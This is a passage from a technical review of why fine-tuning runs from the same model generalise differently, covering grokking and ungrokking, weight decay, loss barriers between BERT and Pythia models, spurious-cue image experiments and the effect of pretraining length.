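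Li and Sreedhar also tracked the average difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he". In the two runs where this measure passed their checks, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. Accuracy therefore fell abruptly when one preference overtook the other. The loss stays steady for a slightly different reason than in the question task. The web text contains some evidence for the "she" rule, but so little that abandoning the rule hardly changes the average loss across all the text.

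### Which data leave a run undecided?

In the question task, which rule a model learns depends on the half of the training examples that are statements it only has to repeat. These statements can include a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn sentence, without showing how to form the question. Linguists call this centre embedding, and Qin and colleagues use it to measure how complex the data are.

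When none of the copied statements were centre-embedded, none of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule. When all of them were, the models strongly favoured it. Qin and colleagues explain that in simpler sentences the last few words are enough to predict the verb, while a centre-embedded sentence requires the model to connect the verb to a subject further back. Their experiment supports this explanation less firmly than it supports the effect of the data.

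Small amounts of the rarer kind of sentence made a large difference. Adding 1% simpler statements to a training set of centre-embedded ones markedly reduced the chance of learning the hierarchical rule. Models trained on 99% simpler statements reliably learnt the linear rule. When Qin and colleagues removed the last 1% of centre-embedded statements, the models learnt neither rule and scored about 25%, close to guessing.

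Complexity influences which rule a model learns, and diversity influences whether it settles on a rule at all. Qin and colleagues measure diversity by counting the different sentence structures in the data, ignoring vocabulary. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure. They varied the number of structures among the centre-embedded statements and kept the number of examples fixed:

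- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable but the models had mostly memorised. When there was only one, they applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones, and guessed on the rest.
- With 5 to 20 structures, OOD accuracy oscillated.
- With 50 or more, training was stable again and the models reliably followed the hierarchical rule.

The same three ranges appeared with data that favoured the linear rule. As data becomes more varied, runs can therefore become less predictable before they become more predictable, and a steady OOD score doesn't prove that a model has learnt a general rule.

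*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports a similar unstable zone for generative models that learn a parity rule (roughly, whether a group of binary digits contains an even number of ones). Near the limit of what the models could learn from the available data, they picked up the rule after anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the run. With smaller groups, which make the rule easier, they picked it up abruptly and at nearly the same time for every seed.

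### Why a better rule can win late

Competition between rules explains why the loss stays steady, but not why training would favour the hierarchical rule after the linear one has already fitted the data. The same question arises in grokking, where test accuracy rises late in training.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, call the late move to the hierarchical rule structural grokking. They trained models for 300,000 steps with ten seeds. Average OOD accuracy on the question task was below 40% when ID accuracy levelled off, but approached 90% with the full training. Earlier studies had stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off and concluded that ordinary transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can't learn the rule. Stopping early preserved good behaviour in the insecure-code experiments, but here it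 prevents good behaviour from appearing, and the ID score doesn't show when to stop in either case.

Murty and colleagues describe the improvement as gradual, but their main curves are averages over ten seeds. Qin and colleagues found large swings in individual runs on the same task, so the averages probably hide much sharper changes. Success also depended on model depth, with most seeds succeeding at medium depth and few in very shallow or very deep models.

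The most developed explanation of ordinary grokking comes from Google DeepMind. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, assume that a network can fit its training data with two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One memorises the examples and the other computes a general solution. Three conditions together produce grokking:

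- Only the general circuit gives good answers on new inputs.
- The general circuit takes longer to learn.
- The general circuit is more efficient, in that it needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers.

Efficiency matters because of weight decay. The total that training minimises is

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the norm, or overall size, of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. Suppose that the memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain level of confidence and the general circuit needs only 20. The second term is then 450α for the first circuit and 200α for the second. Replacing one with the other lowers the total by 250α, even if the prediction loss, which is what a plot of training loss usually shows, stays the same. So training can still have a reason to change the network after the plotted curve has gone flat.

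Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation that adds the outputs of the two circuits, much like the sum of points above. Grokking appeared when all three conditions held. Test loss never fell when the general circuit was the less efficient one, and it fell without delay when both circuits learnt at the same speed.

Experiments on the modular-arithmetic networks mentioned earlier also point to weight decay. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers that add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). Test accuracy jumped while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

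According to the efficiency account, a memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, because it has to store every new example, while the general circuit's weights don't need to grow. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and below that size training should favour memorisation. Varma and colleagues tested this by training a network on modular addition until its test accuracy was perfect, then continuing on only part of the data. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The network already fitted every example in the smaller dataset, so the prediction loss alone would have changed it little.

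As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect final accuracy. Accuracy changed sharply with dataset size, but the comparison is between finished runs trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how many steps any one run took to lose the general solution. The "she" rule in web text disappeared without any reduction in the data, so Li and Sreedhar call that case "natural" ungrokking. They found it easier to destroy a rule than to restore one. Reversing the pronouns after girls' names in a collection of children's stories removed the rule in all three runs, but adding supporting examples to the web text did not bring it back.

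Near the critical size, Varma and colleagues found behaviour that looks more like the oscillating question models. Of 200 runs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and in the one they show in detail, accuracy spiked several times before settling at 83%. They don't explain the spikes. Efficiency can explain a late shift in one direction, but repeated reversals seem to need something else, perhaps two circuits of nearly equal efficiency and some noise in training. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and that realistic tasks may involve many circuits of intermediate efficiency, which would make a sharp transition less likely.

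### How small a difference can tip a run

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeated training runs with the same seed, data and starting weights, changing only the number of processor threads. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The task was addition modulo 10, and a run counted as grokking if its accuracy on held-out sums ever reached 70%. Of 300 seeds, 49 switched between grokking and not grokking. One seed's best accuracy fell from 80% to 0%, and another's rose from 25% to 100%.

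The total number of runs that grokked hardly changed, from 74 on one thread to 81 on four. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the totals were 86 and 85. The proportion of runs that grok is therefore fairly stable for a given set-up, even though the outcome of a particular run may depend on rounding. Ootani had earlier suspected from a handful of runs that GPUs suppress grokking, but the effect vanished with more seeds. This adds to the doubt about the insecure-code onsets, which are based on two seeds per model.

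Ootani infers that the general solution occupies a shallow basin that rounding errors can keep a training run from entering. The inference rests on the changed outcomes rather than on measurements of the loss surface.

### Grokking does not always extend to OOD inputs

Most grokking experiments test new examples of the same kind as the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested ID and OOD inputs separately. Their models learnt artificial facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and had to combine them to give the year in which Barack's wife was born. The training data also included some combinations drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only individually, and the OOD test used combinations of these.

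Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on new ID combinations was still below 10%. ID accuracy approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on OOD combinations had not improved even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues found that the OOD failure comes from the order in which the model looks up facts. The lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife) and the upper layers look up the second (her year of birth), so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact that comes second. Training doesn't lead them to store copies of facts that never appear in combinations. In another task, comparing two people's ages, the model looks up both facts in the same layers, and grokking extended to OOD inputs. A late rise in ID accuracy is therefore weak evidence about OOD accuracy unless one knows how the model reaches its answers.

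These results also complicate the idea of a critical dataset size. When Wang and colleagues added facts but kept the ratio of combinations to single facts the same, the delay did not shrink, whereas raising the ratio shortened it. They argue that the make-up of the data matters more than the amount. They still accept that efficiency explains grokking, since a higher ratio gives a memorising circuit more to store for each fact.

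### What may carry over to fine-tuning

The point about the loss should apply fully to fine-tuning, because it requires only that more than one rule fit the fine-tuning data. Ungrokking is also close to fine-tuning, since it involves further training on a smaller dataset. Ootani did start from a pretrained model, but it had fewer than 12,000 weights and scored no better than chance on standard tests.

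Weight decay acts slowly, so it is less likely to matter and probably did not cause the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 after step 8. At the settings that Wang and colleagues used, it shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. Over 700,000 steps, that would reduce a weight that nothing else maintained to less than a thousandth of its size, but over the 43 steps of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, it would remove about 0.04%. In their open models, LoRA also kept the original weights fixed, so weight decay could not shrink those at all.

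It is also uncertain how common grokking is outside small experiments. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that it occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and has little practical importance. They accept that other desirable properties, including OOD accuracy, can keep improving after ordinary test accuracy levels off. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena during pretraining, which gives some reason to think it is more widespread. Larger models may be less prone to the opposite effect, since Li and Sreedhar saw the "she" rule collapse in the smallest of the publicly available Pythia language models but not in those with 410 million weights or more.

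The clearest parallel in real fine-tuning comes from image models. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. The models had been pretrained with CLIP, which matches images with their captions. The researchers fine-tuned each model for 70 epochs on 6,400 pictures of one type, such as random squiggles or handwritten characters, then tested it on three other types, including photographs of everyday objects.

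A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles and above 96% on each of the three OOD sets. Four of its five seeds came close to 100% on all three sets, but the fifth did much worse on all of them. A convolutional version fine-tuned on characters also varied by seed, with three seeds above 80% and two well below. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and Tartaglini and colleagues say that only the batching of the training data was random. They conclude that the order of the examples decides whether a model learns the general solution.

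Five seeds are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and this is the only combination of model and training data whose seeds split into two groups on all three OOD sets. But question models split similarly, with some ending at 0% and others at 100%, and some BERT classifiers also fall into two groups. The five seeds are finished models, so we can't tell whether the low-scoring ones never found the general solution or found it and then lost it.

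## Do models in the same basin generalise in the same way?

McCoy and colleagues suggested that their 100 BERT models behaved differently on HANS because the loss has many low points and each run reaches one of them by chance. If they are right, models that behave alike on HANS should share a basin, with barriers separating them from models that behave differently. Juneja and colleagues looked for those barriers between the same 100 models.

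The models differ mostly on the HANS examples where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The range was only 1% to 14% where the subsequence shortcut fails, and 3% to 24% where the constituent shortcut fails. Juneja and colleagues call models that score high on the overlap examples "generalizing" and those that score low "heuristic". These labels are relative, since guessing scores 50% and even the best of the 100 models barely beat that.

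### A ridge between two groups of models

Juneja and colleagues first took the five best and five worst models on overlap examples and measured the MNLI loss at every tenth of the way along straight lines between pairs of them. The generalising models were well connected to each other, as were the heuristic models, but lines between the two groups tended to cross a barrier. These barriers were unexpected given Neyshabur and colleagues' results with image models.

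The ordinary barrier compares a line only with its two ends, so it can miss a ridge between two low stretches. Suppose that the loss is 0.30 at both models, falls to 0.20 a quarter of the way along, climbs to 0.29 at the midpoint, falls to 0.20 again and ends at 0.30. The loss never rises above the level of the ends, so the barrier is zero, but anyone walking along the line would cross a ridge 0.09 high. The convexity gap includes such ridges. For models A and B it is

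CG(A, B) = max over β and γ of barrier(βA + (1 − β)B, γA + (1 − γ)B),

with β and γ between 0 and 1. This is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. In the example it is 0.09, measured from one dip to the other.

Juneja and colleagues computed the gap for every pair of the 100 models, then applied spectral clustering, which turns pairwise distances into positions and looks for groups. This gave one cluster of 12 models and another of 88. The 12 did badly on overlap examples but tended to do better than the rest on examples where the constituent shortcut fails. Juneja and colleagues infer that these 12 treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, because a model that ignores grammar can't apply a shortcut about grammatical units. The other 88 seem to have learnt some grammar, along with the shortcuts that depend on it.

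They repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In QQP, a set of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Its OOD counterpart, PAWS-QQP, contains questions whose words have been rearranged, sometimes changing the meaning. In CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English ("Betsy buttered the toast") or not ("Betsy buttered at the toast"). The OOD sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences. The table gives each cluster's average score and the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations of the larger cluster. F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy, and 1 is a perfect score on both.

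| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ID (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
| HANS overlap examples, OOD (accuracy) | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| QQP, ID (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP, OOD (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, ID (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, OOD (Matthews correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

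Many researchers had already expected models to generalise better when the loss around them is flat than when it is sharp. In a flat region, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, while in a sharp region they raise it a lot. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss within a tiny box around a model's weights. Sharpness predicted accuracy on overlap examples poorly, and a model's cluster predicted it much better. Convexity gaps on the training loss also predicted overlap accuracy, so in principle one could identify a heuristic model without held-out data.

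### How much do the clusters explain?

Most of the variation on HANS lies within the larger cluster. The standard deviation of accuracy on overlap examples was 11.0 percentage points among its 88 models and 3.3 among the 12 in the smaller cluster. Cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in overlap accuracy, calculated from these figures and the two averages. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16%, so membership of that cluster is informative about a model's accuracy. Membership of the larger cluster is much less informative, because that cluster includes the model that scored 55% and, given the wide spread, probably some that did as badly as the 12. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it describes a division of the 100 models by overlap accuracy as "essentially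 equivalent" to a division by connectivity.

A model's exact position relative to the centres of the two clusters predicts how it generalises better than its cluster alone does. The correlation between this position and overlap accuracy was −0.65 even when Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on half as many examples, compared with −0.49 when they replaced the convexity gap with the ordinary barrier. Models near the edge of the larger cluster behaved a little more like the heuristic ones. The differences in generalisation are therefore partly gradual, which the picture of two separate basins leaves out.

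The clusters also differ in ID accuracy. The gap on MNLI is only half a percentage point, but the 100 models vary so little there that it amounts to 2.5 standard deviations, which in those terms is larger than the gap on HANS. On QQP, the ID scores separate the clusters far better than the OOD scores do. The best model in the smaller cluster is five standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on QQP, but only 0.6 below it on PAWS-QQP. One could therefore argue that the clusters simply separate better models from worse ones, and that the OOD difference follows from that.

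Juneja and colleagues point out that, on MNLI, accuracy on the constituent examples falls as ID accuracy rises. A model that was simply worse should not do better on those examples, so at least on this task the clusters probably reflect a difference in rules. Juneja and colleagues have no similar evidence for QQP, and they accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture what distinguishes the QQP clusters. They also used the same validation examples to measure the convexity gaps and the ID scores, which may exaggerate the link between the two.

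The CoLA result depends on a single model. Of the 48 that Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned, one accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps, and it had an average ID score and the best OOD score. One would expect this if basins matched generalisation strategies, but with only one such model it could easily be a coincidence. On CoLA the model outside the main cluster generalised better, whereas on the other two tasks the larger cluster did, so a cluster's size doesn't indicate how well its models generalise.

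It is also uncertain whether barriers are the relevant property. The Euclidean distance between two models' weights, which ignores the loss, divides the models into equally clear groups and predicts OOD behaviour about as well. In an extreme case, there might be no separate basins, only a single round hill with every model somewhere on its rim, so that models further apart would always have a higher barrier between them. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because the relationship between distance and convexity gap differs within and between clusters, but they find no sharp division between the two cases.

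Heuristic and generalising models could also be connected by curved paths along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, but the HANS loss rose to a peak along the way. On straight lines between the same kinds of model, only the MNLI loss peaked. The region of low MNLI loss therefore contains many models that generalise badly, including some on paths that lead to good ones. We can infer very little about two models' OOD behaviour from the fact that a curved low-loss path connects them.

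### When does a run settle in a cluster?

Juneja and colleagues compared their QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether heuristic models just need more training to reach the better cluster. Heuristic models near the boundary between the clusters drifted towards the larger one. Models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, so their membership became more fixed as training continued. They conclude that basins can trap a run, and that measurements early in training may reveal which rule the model will end up with.

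The drift may involve little change in OOD behaviour, because the two QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP. Three stages are also too few to tell whether a model crosses the boundary suddenly or gradually. MNLI would be a better test because the difference in OOD behaviour is large there, but the 100 MNLI models came from McCoy and colleagues as finished models.

### Training the classifier head first

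When fine-tuning begins, the classifier on top of BERT (its "head") still has random weights. The head makes large errors at first, and correcting them also changes the pretrained layers underneath. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show how this can harm OOD accuracy. They analyse a small linear network,

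f(x) = vᵀBx,

where B turns the input into pretrained features and v is the head. The gradient of the training loss with respect to B is a combination of the training inputs. Training therefore changes how B responds to directions that occur in the training data, and leaves its response to all other directions as it was.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the head starts by multiplying it by 1. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. If we train only the head, it rises to 2 and the network is right on every input. If we train everything in very small steps, the head and the feature's weight on x₁ both rise to about 1.41. Their product is 2, so the training loss is zero, but the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1. For the input (0, 1), the network now gives about 1.41 instead of 2.

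The remedy is to train the head alone and then the whole network, so that little error remains to change the features once they are free to change. On ten pairs of ID and OOD image sets, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy ID and 59% OOD, while training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave 1% higher ID accuracy and 10% higher OOD accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

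When the pretrained features were good and the OOD data were very different from the training data, ordinary fine-tuning did not match the OOD accuracy of head-only training at any point in the run, so early stopping could not make up the difference. However, ordinary fine-tuning could do better OOD when the pretrained features were weaker or the two kinds of data were very similar.

When Juneja and colleagues trained the head on MNLI before fine-tuning the whole model, most of the clustering disappeared, though a slight outlier remained. They had expected this because finding the best head for frozen features is a convex problem, so every run should begin full training from nearly the same place. Much of the clustering therefore seems to come from the head's random initialisation. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters even with ordinary fine-tuning.

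However, the distribution of scores on overlap examples shifted only slightly. Removing most of the clustering did not remove most of the variation, which suggests that basins are not the main reason the BERT models differ on HANS. This is consistent with the estimate that clusters account for less than a third of the variation.

### Does a barrier mean that two models work differently?

With BERT, researchers have to guess from test scores which rules a model uses. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) instead uses image datasets built to control which rules are available. One dataset adds a box of 3 × 3 pixels to pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and the position of the box indicates the class. A model can then classify a picture by its content or by the position of the box, which is a spurious cue because it has nothing to do with the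 object shown.

They call a model invariant to a change in the input if making that change at random does not raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. A model that relies on the box is affected when the box moves but not when the picture behind it is replaced, while a model that relies on the picture shows the opposite pattern. The definition depends only on behaviour under controlled changes, so it can be applied without inspecting the network's insides.

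Lubana and colleagues found a loss barrier on the straight line between models trained with and without the box, even after matching up the models' neurons. They could still join the models by a simple curve of low loss. Based on such experiments, they conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two models that fit the same data, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons, then the models use different mechanisms.

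The abstract says that the paper demonstrates this implication from a barrier to different mechanisms, but the main text calls it a conjecture and supports it with experiments. The accompanying proof, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, mainly establishes an implication in the other direction, from different mechanisms to a barrier. It shows that models relying on cues of unequal complexity, meaning cues that need different numbers of boundaries to read, cannot be joined by a straight low-loss line. For the loss to stay at zero along the whole line, matching neurons in the two models must switch on for the same inputs, and Lubana and colleagues argue that this can't happen if one cue needs more boundaries than the other.

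In a small test of the same set-up, two networks could be joined after their neurons were matched if they relied on the same complex cue, but not if they relied on cues of different complexity. This agrees with both the conjecture and the proof.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a spurious cue in place

Lubana and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 47,500 pictures, 60% of which had the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without it. With a medium learning rate, the classifier scored 75.7% on clean pictures. Accuracy rose to 98.4% when the box was in the right position and fell to 23.6% when its position was random. When they kept the box and replaced the picture behind it, the model still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time, a dependence that a test on clean pictures alone would not have revealed.

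Kumar and colleagues' linear network suggests why. Clean pictures contain no boxes, so the loss does not penalise a model for responding to boxes, just as nothing in the earlier example changed the feature's weight on x₂. Deep networks share weights between tasks, so fine-tuning may disturb the response to the box a little, but nothing in the loss specifically favours removing it. Lubana and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to the original model on pictures with the box, and responded to the box in much the same way.

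A large learning rate did produce a barrier and made the model ignore the box. But with only 2,500 clean pictures, it often lowered accuracy on clean pictures too, probably because it erased much of what the model had learnt in pretraining. When every pretraining picture had contained the box, fine-tuning changed the mechanism even at a small learning rate, because the model had learnt nothing useful about the pictures themselves and had to learn a new rule.

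Training the head first protects pretrained features, including bad ones, and it did not help here. Accuracy with a randomly placed box was 21.0%, slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Lubana and colleagues therefore tried to create a barrier. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. The first raises the loss on the line between the new model and the original. The second makes the network's internal representations of pictures with and without the box more alike. The resulting model scored 73.4% on pictures with a randomly placed box, nearly as high as its 74.1% on clean pictures. When the picture behind the box was replaced, the model followed the box only 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

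This is some support for the conjecture, but the barrier does not explain the whole result. Without the barrier term, accuracy with a random box was still 69.3%, though on a harder dataset with 100 classes, removing the term cut accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%. The method also has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it trains on pictures that contain the cue. A barrier may indicate that a model has changed its rule, but the new rule can be just as bad. When Lubana and colleagues kept the barrier term but dropped the other, some models learnt to answer against the cue. On a dataset with clothing pictures as the cue, one such model scored 74.2% without the cue and only 40.4% with it.

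### Different rules without a barrier

It would be convenient if the converse held as well, so that models without a barrier between them always generalised alike. Two weights are enough to show that this is false. Take a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, the input (1, 1) with the correct output 1. The squared error is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Model A has weights (1, 0) and model B has weights (0, 1), and both have zero loss. Every point on the line between them has weights (α, 1 − α), which also add up to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line. There is no barrier and no convexity gap, so the two models share a basin by either measure. But on the input (1, 0), A predicts 1 and B predicts 0. They make the same predictions on the training data because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there.

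If any output above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the answer for (1, 0) flips from "no" to "yes" at the midpoint of the path from B to A, while the training loss stays at exactly zero. A sudden change in OOD behaviour therefore does not require a loss barrier.

Gradient descent would not follow this path by itself, because it always changes both weights by the same amount, which keeps w₁ − w₂ constant. The starting weights alone therefore determine which rule the model learns. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at A, and one that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at B.

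Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models can always be joined in this way, whatever their mechanisms. They argue that such pairs rarely arise in practice, because gradient descent tends to use all equally simple cues at once. The two-weight model is consistent with this if training starts at (0, 0), since it then ends at (0.5, 0.5) and uses both inputs equally. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which may already favour one cue. The BERT models in the larger cluster are also a practical example of fairly well-connected models that differ widely on HANS.

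### Barriers between models that compute the same thing

A loss barrier between two models can also mislead, because the models may behave identically on every input. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections. Transformers have further symmetries in their attention heads, the parts that work out which words in a text are relevant to each other. A head turns each word into a "query" and a "key" and compares words by multiplying queries with keys. If we flip the sign of every query and every key, the products are unchanged. But halfway between the old weights and the new ones, all queries and keys are zero, so the head can no longer compare words, and the loss can rise there even though the networks at both ends compute the same function.

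More generally, one can multiply the queries Q by any invertible matrix M and cancel its effect in the keys K:

(QM)(K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard attention has essentially no symmetries beyond these matrix changes, a similar pair of changes to the head's output, and the reordering of heads. Many current models have fewer symmetries because they use rotary position encodings, which insert a rotation between query and key that depends on the distance between the two words. With that rotation in between, most choices of M no longer cancel. For a head of size 64, M has 4,096 freely adjustable numbers in the standard design, but only 64 with rotary encodings.

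Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers would vanish once neurons were matched up, but this was hard to confirm in realistic networks. Kiss and colleagues note that an early demonstration worked only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and that the first demonstration for transformers came in 2025. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, then extended this result to much larger language models. They used pairs of published models from the Pythia family, one trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicates.

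For the pair with 160 million weights, the barrier on the straight line between the original weights was 6.28 on Wikipedia text. Choosing the symmetries that made the two sets of weights most similar reduced it only to 6.04. Li and Shen then used gradient descent to adjust the symmetries of both models to lower the loss on the line between them. This reduced the barrier to 0.18 without changing what either model computed.

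Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. The two original models had perplexities of 71 and 65. Halfway between them, perplexity was about 36,000 before alignment and 73 afterwards.

The connection is less perfect than the barrier of 0.18 suggests. Perplexity falls to between 45 and 48 near both ends of the aligned line, but climbs to 82 between these dips. Loss therefore rises by about 0.58 between the dips, so the convexity gap is at least three times the barrier. The dips probably arise because Li and Shen chose the symmetries using text from the same source. That choice can fit the mixtures of the two original models to that kind of text, though it leaves the original models unchanged.

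Larger models gave mixed results. The barrier was 0.18 for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, but 1.53 for a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion. The mixed model could lose other abilities even when the barrier was low. For Pythia models with 410 million weights, the barrier was 0.37, but accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 81.5% to 60.0% in the mixed model. On another set, where guessing would score about 25%, it fell from 51.9% to 35.7%. How closely connected two models are can therefore depend on the kind of text used to test them.

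### What "basin" can still mean

Before alignment, the two small Pythia models appeared to lie in different basins. Afterwards they appeared nearly to share one, although their behaviour had not changed. Saying that two models are in the same basin is therefore incomplete without saying which symmetries were allowed for and which data the loss was measured on. As Yao and colleagues observe, models trained entirely separately usually have a barrier between their raw weights, so such a barrier is hardly any evidence that they generalise differently.

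A loss barrier between two models is stronger evidence of a real difference if they were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Juneja and colleagues tried to match up the neurons within each attention head of their BERT models, and the best match left every neuron where it was. They did not try continuous changes such as multiplication by M, so these might still explain part of the barriers. They seem unlikely to explain all of it, because three epochs of fine-tuning probably do not change a network's internal coordinates very much.

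Even models within one of Juneja and colleagues' clusters share a basin only approximately. Their plot of the loss on the plane through three models from the same cluster shows a small rise in the middle of the triangle. All the models in a cluster can therefore be connected in pairs without forming the convex region that the definition of a basin requires.

A model soup is a single network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, so running it takes no more compute than running one of them. The method depends on linear mode connectivity because the average of two models is the midpoint of the line between them, where loss barriers usually peak. With three or more models, the average lies inside the shape they span, and the loss has to be low there too.

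Juneja and colleagues report that soups have worked well for image classifiers but less well for text classifiers. They suggest that text soups may have mixed models from different basins, though they did not test this. Averaging within a basin can help. Between two heuristic models, the HANS loss fell well below either model's own loss, though accuracy did not always improve. Training the head first should make soups safer by lowering the barriers, but Juneja and colleagues point out that it also makes the models more alike, so there is less to gain from combining them.

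## Does longer pretraining make the outcome of fine-tuning more predictable?

Shared pretraining seems to make separate fine-tuning runs agree, at least for image models. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks trained from scratch but none between networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights. The fine-tuned pairs also tended to get the same test images wrong. The Euclidean distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178 to 219 on all four new tasks, compared with about 800 between two networks trained from scratch on photographs, clip art or quick sketches. On chest X-rays, networks trained from scratch were only 255 apart but still had a barrier between them, so distance alone does not determine whether two networks share a basin.

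This compares some pretraining with none, so it gives little evidence about the effect of more pretraining. The closest test of pretraining length is by Neyshabur and colleagues, though it measured accuracy rather than agreement between runs. They found they could start fine-tuning from earlier ImageNet checkpoints without losing accuracy on the new task. They think the earliest usable checkpoint depends on when the model enters its final basin during pretraining.

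Training is path-dependent to the degree that its outcome depends on incidental details such as the seed. "Outcome" can mean whether two runs end in the same basin, whether they treat OOD inputs the same way, or whether they treat OOD inputs well. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. The two-weight model described earlier has solutions that share a basin but give opposite answers on a new input, and the first four models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS behaved similarly but performed badly.

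RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found that its fine-tuned models did significantly better than BERT's on the HANS overlap examples and formed no clear clusters, whereas BERT's fell into two groups. The barriers between RoBERTa models were still about as high as those between BERT models, so the runs had not all ended up in one basin.

RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of longer pretraining. Juneja and colleagues mention length only as one possible influence on which basin a run reaches.

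### Why longer pretraining might make runs agree

The argument for the conjecture has four steps:

1. Models joined by a straight low-loss line tend to use similar mechanisms. If every run from a pretrained model ends up connected to the others, fine-tuning is roughly path-independent.
2. Fine-tuned BERT models are often disconnected. RoBERTa and T5, a language model from Google, had longer pretraining, and their fine-tuned versions seem to be better connected.
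3. With enough pretraining, one set of features stands out as the most useful for the new task, so every run uses it. In geometric terms, the pretrained model lies deep in a basin. If the new task suits what the model has already learnt, the fine-tuning loss has a similar basin there, and runs at ordinary learning rates stay in it.
4. Large language models usually see each text only once and stop while their loss is still falling. They are therefore more like BERT than RoBERTa, and their fine-tuning runs should diverge and generalise differently.

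The explanation in terms of features and depth is speculative, as is its extension to large language models. The evidence for the earlier steps is also mixed. Models can share a basin and still follow different rules, and RoBERTa's barriers count against treating it as a clear case of connection. Yujia Qin and colleagues provided more direct support in 2022. They reported that later pretraining checkpoints of a RoBERTa model were more likely to produce connected pairs of models, but they trained only one pair per experiment.

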